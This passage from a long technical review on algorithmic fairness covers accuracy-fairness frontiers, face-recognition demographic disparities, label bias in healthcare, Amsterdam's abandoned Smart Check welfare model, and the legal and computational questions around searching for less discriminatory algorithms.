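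Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and the other to estimate errors and disparity. They repeatedly halve the range of possible λ to get close to the disparity they want. They tested the method on artificial data, on images that many people had labelled, and on Adult. Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had fewer errors at a given disparity than three of the four methods they compared it with, including reductions. The exception was MIFPO, a method for demographic parity that computes a different lower bound on error and is not designed to estimate the true frontier.

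Several methods also made more errors than the most accurate classifier even when they had no fairness requirement to meet. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these methods may be overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training data. Wang and colleagues could not have detected overfitting, because their test cases came from the training data. The two results are compatible because the best methods have little left to gain when the population is known, but can still lose accuracy when they learn from a sample.

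The size of that loss on Adult is uncertain because the soft labels there came from a simple statistical model, logistic regression. If that model was overconfident, the frontier would look better than it is.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) studies equalized odds with a different measure of disparity, which is how much information a prediction carries about a person's group once the true outcome is known. This measure is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. The paper finds that developers can often estimate it directly from counts and penalize it in training, without training another model to approximate it. This gave a steadier trade-off between accuracy and disparity than the methods it was compared with. It helps developers get closer to the best achievable trade-off but does not improve that limit.

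### Newer methods, language models and pretrained tabular models

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on tabular data and looked at each group's results separately. Gains for one group came with losses for another, a pattern the paper calls zero-sum and contrasts with earlier findings in image and language tasks. One would expect this pattern if the methods mostly redistribute decisions without extracting more information from the features, but it does not prove that they have reached the best achievable result.

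Developers can also use a large language model as the classifier by describing a person in text and asking for a prediction. The usual ways to make these predictions fairer are to reword the prompt or change the solved examples in it. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026) compared such methods with traditional debiasing on real tabular datasets and found that the traditional methods consistently did better. One likely reason is that a penalty or a threshold acts directly on the groups' rates, while a developer using a prompt can only ask for fairness. The study does not cover language models released since then.

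Pretrained tabular models are a more promising alternative. The best known is TabPFN. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) explains that its developers trained it once on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it the labelled rows of a new table as examples, and it predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. Methods that retrain the model, such as reductions, do not fit this design, so developers change the examples instead.

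*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tried this with three pretrained models on American census surveys, diabetes records and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. TabPFN generally gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds into the pretraining, so users need no additional step.

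These models may help most where a developer's ordinary model predicts poorly, because any debiasing method can achieve more with a better predictor. None of the comparisons measured how far the methods were from a frontier, so they rank the methods without showing how much improvement is still possible.

### Face analysis, where better prediction changed the result

Early face-analysis programs fell far short of the best achievable result. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men suggested that photographs contain the necessary information and that the programs were failing to use it for darker-skinned women.

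Most later evidence concerns a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the American government's standards institute, published tests of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. An algorithm can fail to recognize that two photographs show the same person (a false non-match) or mistake two different people for the same person (a false match).

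False non-matches had become rare in the best algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 17 of the most accurate had false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for black women and 0.85% for white men. False matches were also rare, but their rates varied much more between groups. In one example from the same tests, given in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the false match rate was 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. Both organizations defend the technology, and each chose figures that support its case.

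*FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page on its continuing tests, attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can photograph very tall or short people at an angle. No algorithm can recover the information missing from such a photograph, so the remedy is a better photograph. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups. NIST scientist Grother (2026) adds in a presentation, *Face Recognition*, that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This suggests that much of the disparity in false matches comes from how developers built the algorithms.

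NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. A better algorithm therefore makes fewer false non-matches, but its false matches can remain just as unequal across groups. For one algorithm from March 2023, Grother gives a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

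Estimating age from a photograph is closer to the *Gender Shades* task. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were both falling among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results.

| Test | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing sex, 2018, worst program | 34.7% (darker-skinned women) | At most 0.8% (lighter-skinned men) | At least 33.9 | At least 43 |
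| False matches, example from 2019 | 0.1% (black women) | 0.01% (white men) | 0.09 | 10 |
| False matches, algorithm from 2023 | 1.4% (Nigerian women over 65) | 0.006% (Polish men aged 20 to 35) | 1.4 | 222 |

The rows do not form a single trend, because they cover different tasks, types of error and groups. Grother picked extreme cases from dozens of combinations of age, sex and country, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest tends to grow as researchers divide people more finely.

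The table shows why gaps and ratios should be reported separately. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* finds in NIST's data that false match rates are often more than 100 times higher in the worst group than in the best, while absolute differences in performance are often below one percentage point. When error rates fall, the gap can shrink while the ratio grows. For example, if they fall from 20% to 2% in one group and from 5% to 0.1% in another, the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.9, but the ratio rises from 4 to 20.

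Some disparities remain because some groups' photographs hold less information. Grother reports that when a 2024 algorithm searched a large database for people first photographed ten years earlier, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who were young teenagers in the first photograph. Faces change quickly at that age, so a more recent photograph would probably help more than a debiasing method.

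How much a small gap matters depends on how people use the system. To unlock a phone, the system makes one comparison. To look for banned customers, a casino compares each visitor with everyone on a list. If F is the false match rate for one comparison and the list has N people, Grother gives the chance of at least one false match as

1 − (1 − F)^N

Suppose the list has 500 people, all of the same age group, sex and country as the visitor. At the rates for the 2023 algorithm, an innocent Polish man aged 20 to 35 would have a 3% chance of a false match, and an innocent Nigerian woman over 65 would be almost certain to get one. A 1.4-point gap in a single comparison becomes a gap of about 97 points. Real lists are more mixed, and some algorithms do not follow this formula. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system will miss more people who are on the list.

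## Limits set by labels, sample size and model choice

A fairness frontier shows what is possible for someone who knows the whole population and can trust its labels. A developer has a limited number of past cases, a particular type of model, and labels that may be wrong. Each of these can create a disparity that the task does not require.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate some of these causes with a thought experiment. A developer trains the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The majority vote of these models about a person is the "main prediction". The average error in a group then has three parts:

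- **Noise** is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes with the available features.
- **Bias** is the error from main predictions that differ from the Bayes-optimal ones. (This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- **Variance** is the error from single models that depart from the main prediction because of the sample they were trained on.

If N, B and V stand for these parts, the gap between two groups is

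gap = |(N_a − N_b) + (B_a − B_b) + (V_a − V_b)|

The same formula works for false positive and false negative rates. For yes-or-no decisions, the noise and variance terms are weighted, because a model that departs from a wrong main prediction happens to be right. The differences can cancel out, so a small gap does not prove that each cause is small.

| Part that differs between groups | Usual cause | Remedy |
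|---|---|---|
| Bias | The type of model fits one group worse | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has fewer or more varied records | More records, especially from that group |
| Noise | The features reveal less about one group | Additional features |

Lending offers a simple example of variance. Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain record repay, in both group A and group B. The best rule approves them all and is wrong 30% of the time. A lender with hundreds of such cases from group A will find this rule. If it has only five from group B and goes by the more common outcome, it will wrongly refuse them all in about 16% of samples. Averaged over all samples, its error in group B is 36.5%. With 25 past cases, the error would fall to 30.7%.

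A debiasing method could also close this gap by making more mistakes in group A. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend finding the cause of the gap first. They accept that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalize the errors without new information or extra bias or variance. But they think constraining a model makes sense only if it is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

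To find the cause, a developer can train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The part of the error that falls as n grows is mostly variance. Separating δ into bias and noise is much harder. But two models that use the same features have the same noise, so a developer can at least compare their biases.

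### What more data changed in three experiments

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on the Adult census data without sex as a feature. The model missed 44.8% of the women with high incomes and 38.8% of the men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%.

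The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data, the gap in false negative rates would still be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates about 8. The gaps with the full dataset were 6 and 7.8 points, so more records of the same kind would slightly narrow the false negative gap but wouldn't reduce the false positive gap. One estimate put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that much of the remaining disparity comes from the features.

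The researchers then looked for the group with the largest disparity. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. More detailed job categories for managers might therefore help, but the researchers did not test this.

In one study, the medical task was to predict deaths in hospital from the notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%. Hispanic and black patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%). Group size and base rates alone therefore do not predict which groups will have higher error rates. More data narrowed some of the gaps between groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30%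 depending on ethnicity, so additional information might be most useful for them.

In the third task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the model's squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimate that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate this gap.

The remedies can also conflict. When the researchers fitted a separate model for each group, which should reduce bias, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

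### Whether limited data makes disparity unavoidable

Than makes a stronger claim, that limited data alone leads to disparity even on tasks where a perfect rule exists. Let h_S be the rule that a method learns from a random sample S, a_b(h_S) its error in group b, and a_r(h_S) its error among everyone else. Than's Theorem 2 concerns the ratio

ε_S = a_r(h_S) / max{a_b(h_S), c}

The constant c (0 < c ≤ 1) keeps the ratio finite when group b's error is close to zero. According to the theorem, for every learning method and sample size n, there is a task that has a perfect rule but on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

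The proof divides the people outside group b into at least 2n equally common types and labels each type by a coin toss. A sample of n people misses at least half the types. Any method errs about half the time on types missing from the sample, so its expected error outside group b is at least 1/4. The ratio's denominator is at most 1, so the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

This does not show disparity, because equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound. A method that is wrong about 25% of people in every group has large errors but no disparity (provided c is at most 0.25). A method that ignores the data and tosses a coin for each person has an expected error of 50% in every group, on every task, so no theorem about all learning methods can rule out parity unless it also requires some accuracy.

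The same construction does produce a disparity if we require low error on group b. Everyone in that group has the same label in Than's proof, so the group is easy to learn. A method whose error there is always at most c must have an expected ratio of at least 1/(4c), which is 2.5 when c is 0.1. A method that learns an easy group well will therefore treat a hard group worse until it has enough data.

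The theorem's bound of 1/4 does not depend on the size of group b, and the errors in the proof occur outside that group. Than's explanation, that small groups are harder to learn, is often true but does not fit this theorem. The number of types also grows with the sample, so the theorem describes a different task for each sample size and does not establish that a disparity on any one task persists as more records are added.

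Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a lower bound on the worst-case average error, where p is group b's share of the population:

worst-case average error ≥ (1 − p) × c / 4

If c shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, so does this bound. But Than's own proof gives a higher bound, (1 − p)/4, for every method, fair or unfair, whatever the value of c. The constant is part of the disparity measure and does not constrain the method. The corollary therefore does not show that requiring fairness makes the task harder.

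### Models too simple for one group

Than's Theorem 3 adapts Theorem 1's lower bound on the average cost to a chosen type of model. Let a_b* be the lowest cost that any model of that type can reach in group b, and suppose it is above zero. The bound then holds for every model of that type, with a_b* replacing the best possible rule's cost in group b, so at parity the average cost is at least a_b*. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 3 does not need a rule that can identify the group's members, because a_b* is by definition the lowest cost available there.

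Suppose a blood test reveals a disease. In group A, only people with high levels are ill. In group B, 20% of people have high levels and 20% have low levels, and all of them are ill, while the other 60% have levels in between and are healthy. A model with a single cut-off can flag the high levels but will miss the low ones, so its error is at least 20% in group B and can be zero in group A. More data would not change this. Equalizing the errors would mean adding mistakes in group A until its error was also 20%. A model that can use group membership and set two cut-offs makes no mistakes in either group.

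Than writes that fairness "remains unattainable" when a model type cannot represent accurate decisions for a group. The theorem proves the weaker claim that parity requires an average error of at least 20% here. A positive a_b* doesn't prove that the model is too simple, because a_b* includes noise. A developer has to try a more flexible model to find out whether it is.

### When the label records something else

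More data and a better model help only if the label is the right one. Chen and colleagues leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) offers a way to think about this bias by distinguishing the "construct space", the qualities a decision-maker would like to know about, from the "observed space", what somebody has measured. A university may care about intelligence but measure IQ, and an employer may care about knowledge of the job but measure years of experience.

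Most of their examples involve features, but labels have the same problem. ProPublica's data on COMPAS recorded new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. A lender can observe repayment only for the applicants it approved.

Friedler and colleagues measure the mismatch as distortion, the smallest number ρ for which every pair of people p and q satisfies

|d(p, q) − d̂(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ρ

where d is the true distance between the two people for the purpose at hand and d̂ is the distance between their records. They describe two assumptions a developer might make:

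- **What you see is what you get.** The distortion is small, so people with similar records really are similar.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have similar abilities, so a large difference between their records comes from how somebody measured them or from earlier discrimination.

Friedler and colleagues show that guaranteeing individual fairness requires assuming that the recorded data accurately reflect people's true attributes, while non-discrimination between groups rests on assuming that the groups are essentially equal in those attributes. Nobody can observe the true attributes, which make up what they call the construct space, so the records alone cannot settle which assumption is right. The choice of assumption affects which fairness criterion makes sense, because equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, depends on the recorded outcomes being right.

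A well-known case from American healthcare shows how much the choice of label can matter. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that selected patients for extra help with complex conditions. The program predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the program looked fair by that measure. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

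If equally ill patients had had the same chance of selection, the black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers trained new models on the same patients, black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. A label that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. A debiasing method that treated cost as the correct label could have met its criterion without correcting the mistake.

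### Recovering the best rule from biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate even when the developer has only biased data and cannot replace the bad labels.

Suppose 2,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. In each group, half pass a check. 80% of those who pass would repay, as would 20% of those who fail. The labels for group A are correct, but a random half of group B's repayers are mislabeled as defaulters.

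| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Failed the check | 100 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

A model that minimizes errors on the recorded labels refuses everyone in group B, because even those who passed the check are mostly recorded as defaulters. Its true accuracy is 70%, compared with 80% for following the check in both groups.

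The lender can add an equal opportunity constraint, measured on the same faulty labels. The check meets it by approving 80% of recorded repayers in each group (800 of 1,000 and 200 of 250). Refusing everyone in group B meets it only if the lender also refuses everyone in group A. That would cause 1,250 errors on the recorded labels, compared with 750 for the check, so the constrained model follows the check. The constraint works because the random mislabelling removes the same proportion of repayers among those who passed and those who failed, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged.

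The general theorem covers mislabelled people and people missing from the data. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. Let ν be the share of group B's positives with a false negative label, and β₊ and β₋ the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

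(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than approving everyone would. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.33 and 0.67. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule errs less than 25% of the time, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, unless it removes or mislabels all of group B's positives.

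Other methods succeed less often. Blum and Stangl give these results for bias against group B:

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule |
| Equalized odds | Recovers the best rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting group B | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Fails |

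The successes of equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the theorem's conditions. Equalized odds fails in the example because the check appears to approve 40% of defaulters in group B and 20% in group A. Demographic parity does lead to the check in this example, because mislabelling does not change how many people pass. It fails when repayers are missing from the data, because the pass rate then looks lower in group B. Blum and Stangl therefore go too far in rejecting demographic parity for every kind of bias they consider.

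The assumptions are demanding. The groups must have equal base rates, and the best rule must approve the same share of each group and make mistakes at the same rate in both, with the mistakes spread evenly. The mislabelling must be random among group B's positives, group A's data must be sound, and the data must be unlimited. If the 250 mislabelled repayers had all passed the check, the check would appear to approve 60% of group B's repayers instead of 80%, and equal opportunity would exclude the best rule.

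*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution and any type of model, provided that the most accurate model of that type is already fair on the true data and is "robust". *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review of responses to the impossibility theorems, concludes from Blum and Stangl's work that fairness need not conflict with accuracy. This is right when the labels are biased in the way Blum and Stangl assume, which a developer who has only those labels cannot check.

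### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into most of these problems when it tried to build a fair classifier for welfare applications. Caseworkers there pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* unusual access to the project.

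Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not sex, age, nationality or likely proxies such as postcodes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, and more than half of the training cases were investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

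The original model's results differed sharply by nationality. A "positive" here is a flag for investigation, so a false positive harms the applicant.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Not worth investigating, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

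The city chose to equalize the measure in the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure depends on the base rate as well as the model's errors. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had the label "investigation worthy". Because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants lacked this label, the gap is 4 points on the city's measure but 18 points on the false positive rate. On the measure in the last row, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants.

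The difference between 47% and 60% raises Friedler and colleagues' question of whether such a difference is real. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes on their forms, or investigators may have judged them more severely, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes a trial of the city's welfare model on applications from 2021 and 2022. The trial had no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

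The city responded by reweighing the training data by nationality, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Lighthouse Reports found that other measures got worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened in the share of flags that were mistaken. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility theorems, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

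The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The disparities returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were positive, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold would easily have solved this. The reversal is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, and a correction fitted to one population may not work in another. Chance may also have contributed. Even if the model wrongly flagged 10% of women and 10% of men on average, in almost one in five pilots with 800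 of each, one group's rate would exceed the other's by 22% or more.

Limits on the evidence also make the causes hard to separate. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The two accounts of the pilot also differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison of the model's biases with the caseworkers', while the article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

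In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, and estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

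The people involved drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model, which is reasonable if the problems were a badly set threshold and too little data. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the idea itself, arguing that officials should not judge people by predictions of behaviour that nobody can really predict. Before the pilot, he had also warned that reweighing by migration background could leave women with such a background worse off without anyone noticing. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, calling the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

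Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city ended the project, it also chose to return to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically. The city promised a report on it, but by June 2025 had postponed the date several times.

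## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities

A developer can sometimes narrow a disparity without a debiasing method or better data by choosing a different model that is just as accurate. In the loan example, approving everyone in group A and nobody in group B is 80% accurate and produces a gap in approval rates of 100 percentage points. Following the check is also 80% accurate, but the gap is 36 points.

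The two rules disagree only about the 640 people who have an even chance of repaying, so the lender's expected accuracy is 80% whatever it decides about them. A lender who compares models only on accuracy could therefore end up with any gap from 36 to 100 points. To narrow the gap below 36 points, the lender would have to refuse people in group A who passed or approve people in group B who failed. This would reduce accuracy, and each point lost would narrow the gap by only 2.3 points.

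Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training set and which random numbers the program starts from. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) estimate how many decisions could change by considering every way of assigning decisions that comes within two percentage points of the best achievable accuracy. An assignment drawn at random from this set gives a different result from the most accurate model for 12% of people in German Credit, 7% in Adult and 5% in Heritage Health, a medical dataset.

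### The argument for a duty to search

American discrimination law gives multiplicity a practical importance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law with a neutral-looking practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group without any intention to discriminate. Such cases usually have three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact.
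2. The defendant shows that a legitimate business need justifies it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less impact.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) apply this to machine learning in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that performs as well as the firm's model, within some tolerance, and has a smaller gap between groups' selection rates. If a model is wrong about 20% of people, another model could be equally accurate but wrong about a different 20%, which would usually change the groups' selection rates. So unless the firm happened to pick the equally accurate model with the smallest gap, a less discriminatory one exists. They conclude that a firm can hardly call its model "necessary" if it hasn't looked for one.

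Black and colleagues would therefore make a reasonable search part of the defendant's burden at step 2. Plaintiffs rarely have the data, money or expertise to train a rival model, while developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate. Measuring each version's disparity as well would add little work. Black and colleagues find some precedent for this in early appeals court rulings, although the Supreme Court left it to plaintiffs in 1975 to show that an alternative exists, and Congress wrote that arrangement into employment law in 1991.

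The claim that such a model almost always exists depends on the firm's model being less accurate than the best possible one. The loan check has no equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap, because it is already the best rule for the available information. If the lender's model were only 78% accurate, some rule with the same accuracy would have a gap of about 31.5 points. The premise is plausible because most real models fall short of the best possible accuracy, but a developer cannot use it to find the better model or predict the size of the improvement. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a large reduction is not guaranteed, especially when the original model makes few errors.

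Their main example is Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model, which turned out to approve significantly fewer black applicants than white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features, adjusted its settings and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. These performed within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's performance, so the monitor considered them equivalent. Upstart declined to adopt this approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The process took nearly two years, during which Upstart replaced the model under investigation.

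The dispute exposes a weakness in the monitor's test. Its margin of uncertainty depends partly on how much data the tester had, and isn't directly related to how much accuracy a lender can reasonably give up. With a small enough test set, almost any two models would count as equivalent. Someone has to set the tolerance on business grounds, but if a court leaves that entirely to the firm, the firm can easily rule out every alternative.

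### What base rates and group sizes allow

A firm might defend itself by arguing that unequal base rates make its disparity unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine this defence in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They measure a classifier's usefulness to the firm as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where λ is the weight on false positives, and ask which combinations of U and the gap in selection rates are possible. If the firm may randomize, the possible combinations fill a polygon. One corner is the perfect classifier, which has U = 1 and a gap equal to the difference in base rates.

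From that corner, only two kinds of change narrow the gap efficiently. The firm can refuse people with the favourable outcome in the group with the higher base rate (group 1), or approve people with the unfavourable outcome in group 2. Each change loses a fixed amount of utility for every point by which it narrows the gap, and the firm should choose the cheaper one. A classifier with no gap can therefore match the firm's model exactly when the model's utility is at most

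U* = 1 − m × (p₁ − p₂), where m = min[n₁ / n₊, λ × n₂ / n₋]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For a model with a higher utility U, the smallest possible gap is

(p₁ − p₂) − (1 − U) / m

In the loan example with λ = 1, m is 1 and U* is 0.4, which corresponds to 70% accuracy. The check's utility is 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), so no rule with equal approval rates can match it, but under the formula a rule could match it with a gap of 20 points instead of 36. Such a rule would approve 400 of group A's repayers, all 200 of group B's repayers and no defaulters. The lender cannot build it, because the check does not identify defaulters precisely enough.

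The formula therefore shows that a firm whose model has a utility below U* cannot blame base rates for its disparity. It is weaker evidence that an alternative is available, because the calculation assumes that a classifier could use the true outcomes, and Laufer and colleagues accept that many points in the polygon correspond to no reasonable model. The fairness frontier, which takes the features into account, is a stricter standard.

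### Why a hard search can still succeed

Firms could also argue that the search is too difficult. Suppose a lender must treat all applicants with the same record, or "type", alike. Approving a type widens or narrows the gap between the groups by a fixed amount and also changes the lender's utility. The lender wants to approve a set of types whose effects on the gap cancel out while keeping utility high. With 50 types, there are more than a quadrillion possible sets.

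Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-hard, even for a firm that knows every type's chance of repaying. A quick method for deciding this would also quickly solve the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. No known method solves every case of subset sum quickly.

This has little bearing on ordinary cases. In the proof, the firm's existing model approves a single person, so its gap is already tiny, and only an exact cancellation would reduce it. A court is unlikely to hold a firm liable for missing so small an improvement. Laufer and colleagues also give an approximation method that finds a model whose gap is within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, in time proportional to n³/ε, where n is the size of the problem. With this method, a firm that has full information can find a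 worthwhile improvement if one exists.

The task is also hard because the lender must accept or refuse each type as a whole. If the lender could hold a lottery for one or two types, the task would become a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Dai and colleagues let the decision-maker treat each person separately. Their method finds the smallest possible gap in selection rates in little more than the time it takes to sort the records.

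All these methods need good estimates of each person's chance of repaying. A developer with a limited sample has to worry more about whether an apparent improvement is real than about computing time.

### Whether the improvement holds for new people

Laufer and colleagues describe a useless rule that is perfectly accurate on the development data and has no disparity among later applicants. It approves exactly the people in the development data who had the favourable outcome, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. The researchers therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a reasonable person would expect it to perform in future, and argue that courts cannot identify one from measured results alone.

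Even a search done in good faith can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and a developer tests each on a separate sample with a typical error of 2 points. The lowest measured gap will be about 5 points, even though that model is no better than the others. Black and colleagues therefore want firms to confirm any reduction on data not used in the search.

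Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search in this way, using sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). They sampled up to 100 of these versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured its gap on a third set of people. The table compares the chosen models with the average of the sampled models on the Adult dataset.

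| Model and source of variation | Change in gap, in points | Change in utility, in points | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant but small, and the random forests also became more useful to the firm. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records and had a very small gap to begin with, no reduction was significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new data in about 1% of the trials, the rate expected from choosing at random among 100 models.

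These results also affect how courts should treat a firm's discarded models. A careful developer will often reject a version that later turns out to have the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against penalizing firms simply for rejecting such a model.

### When a random search can stop

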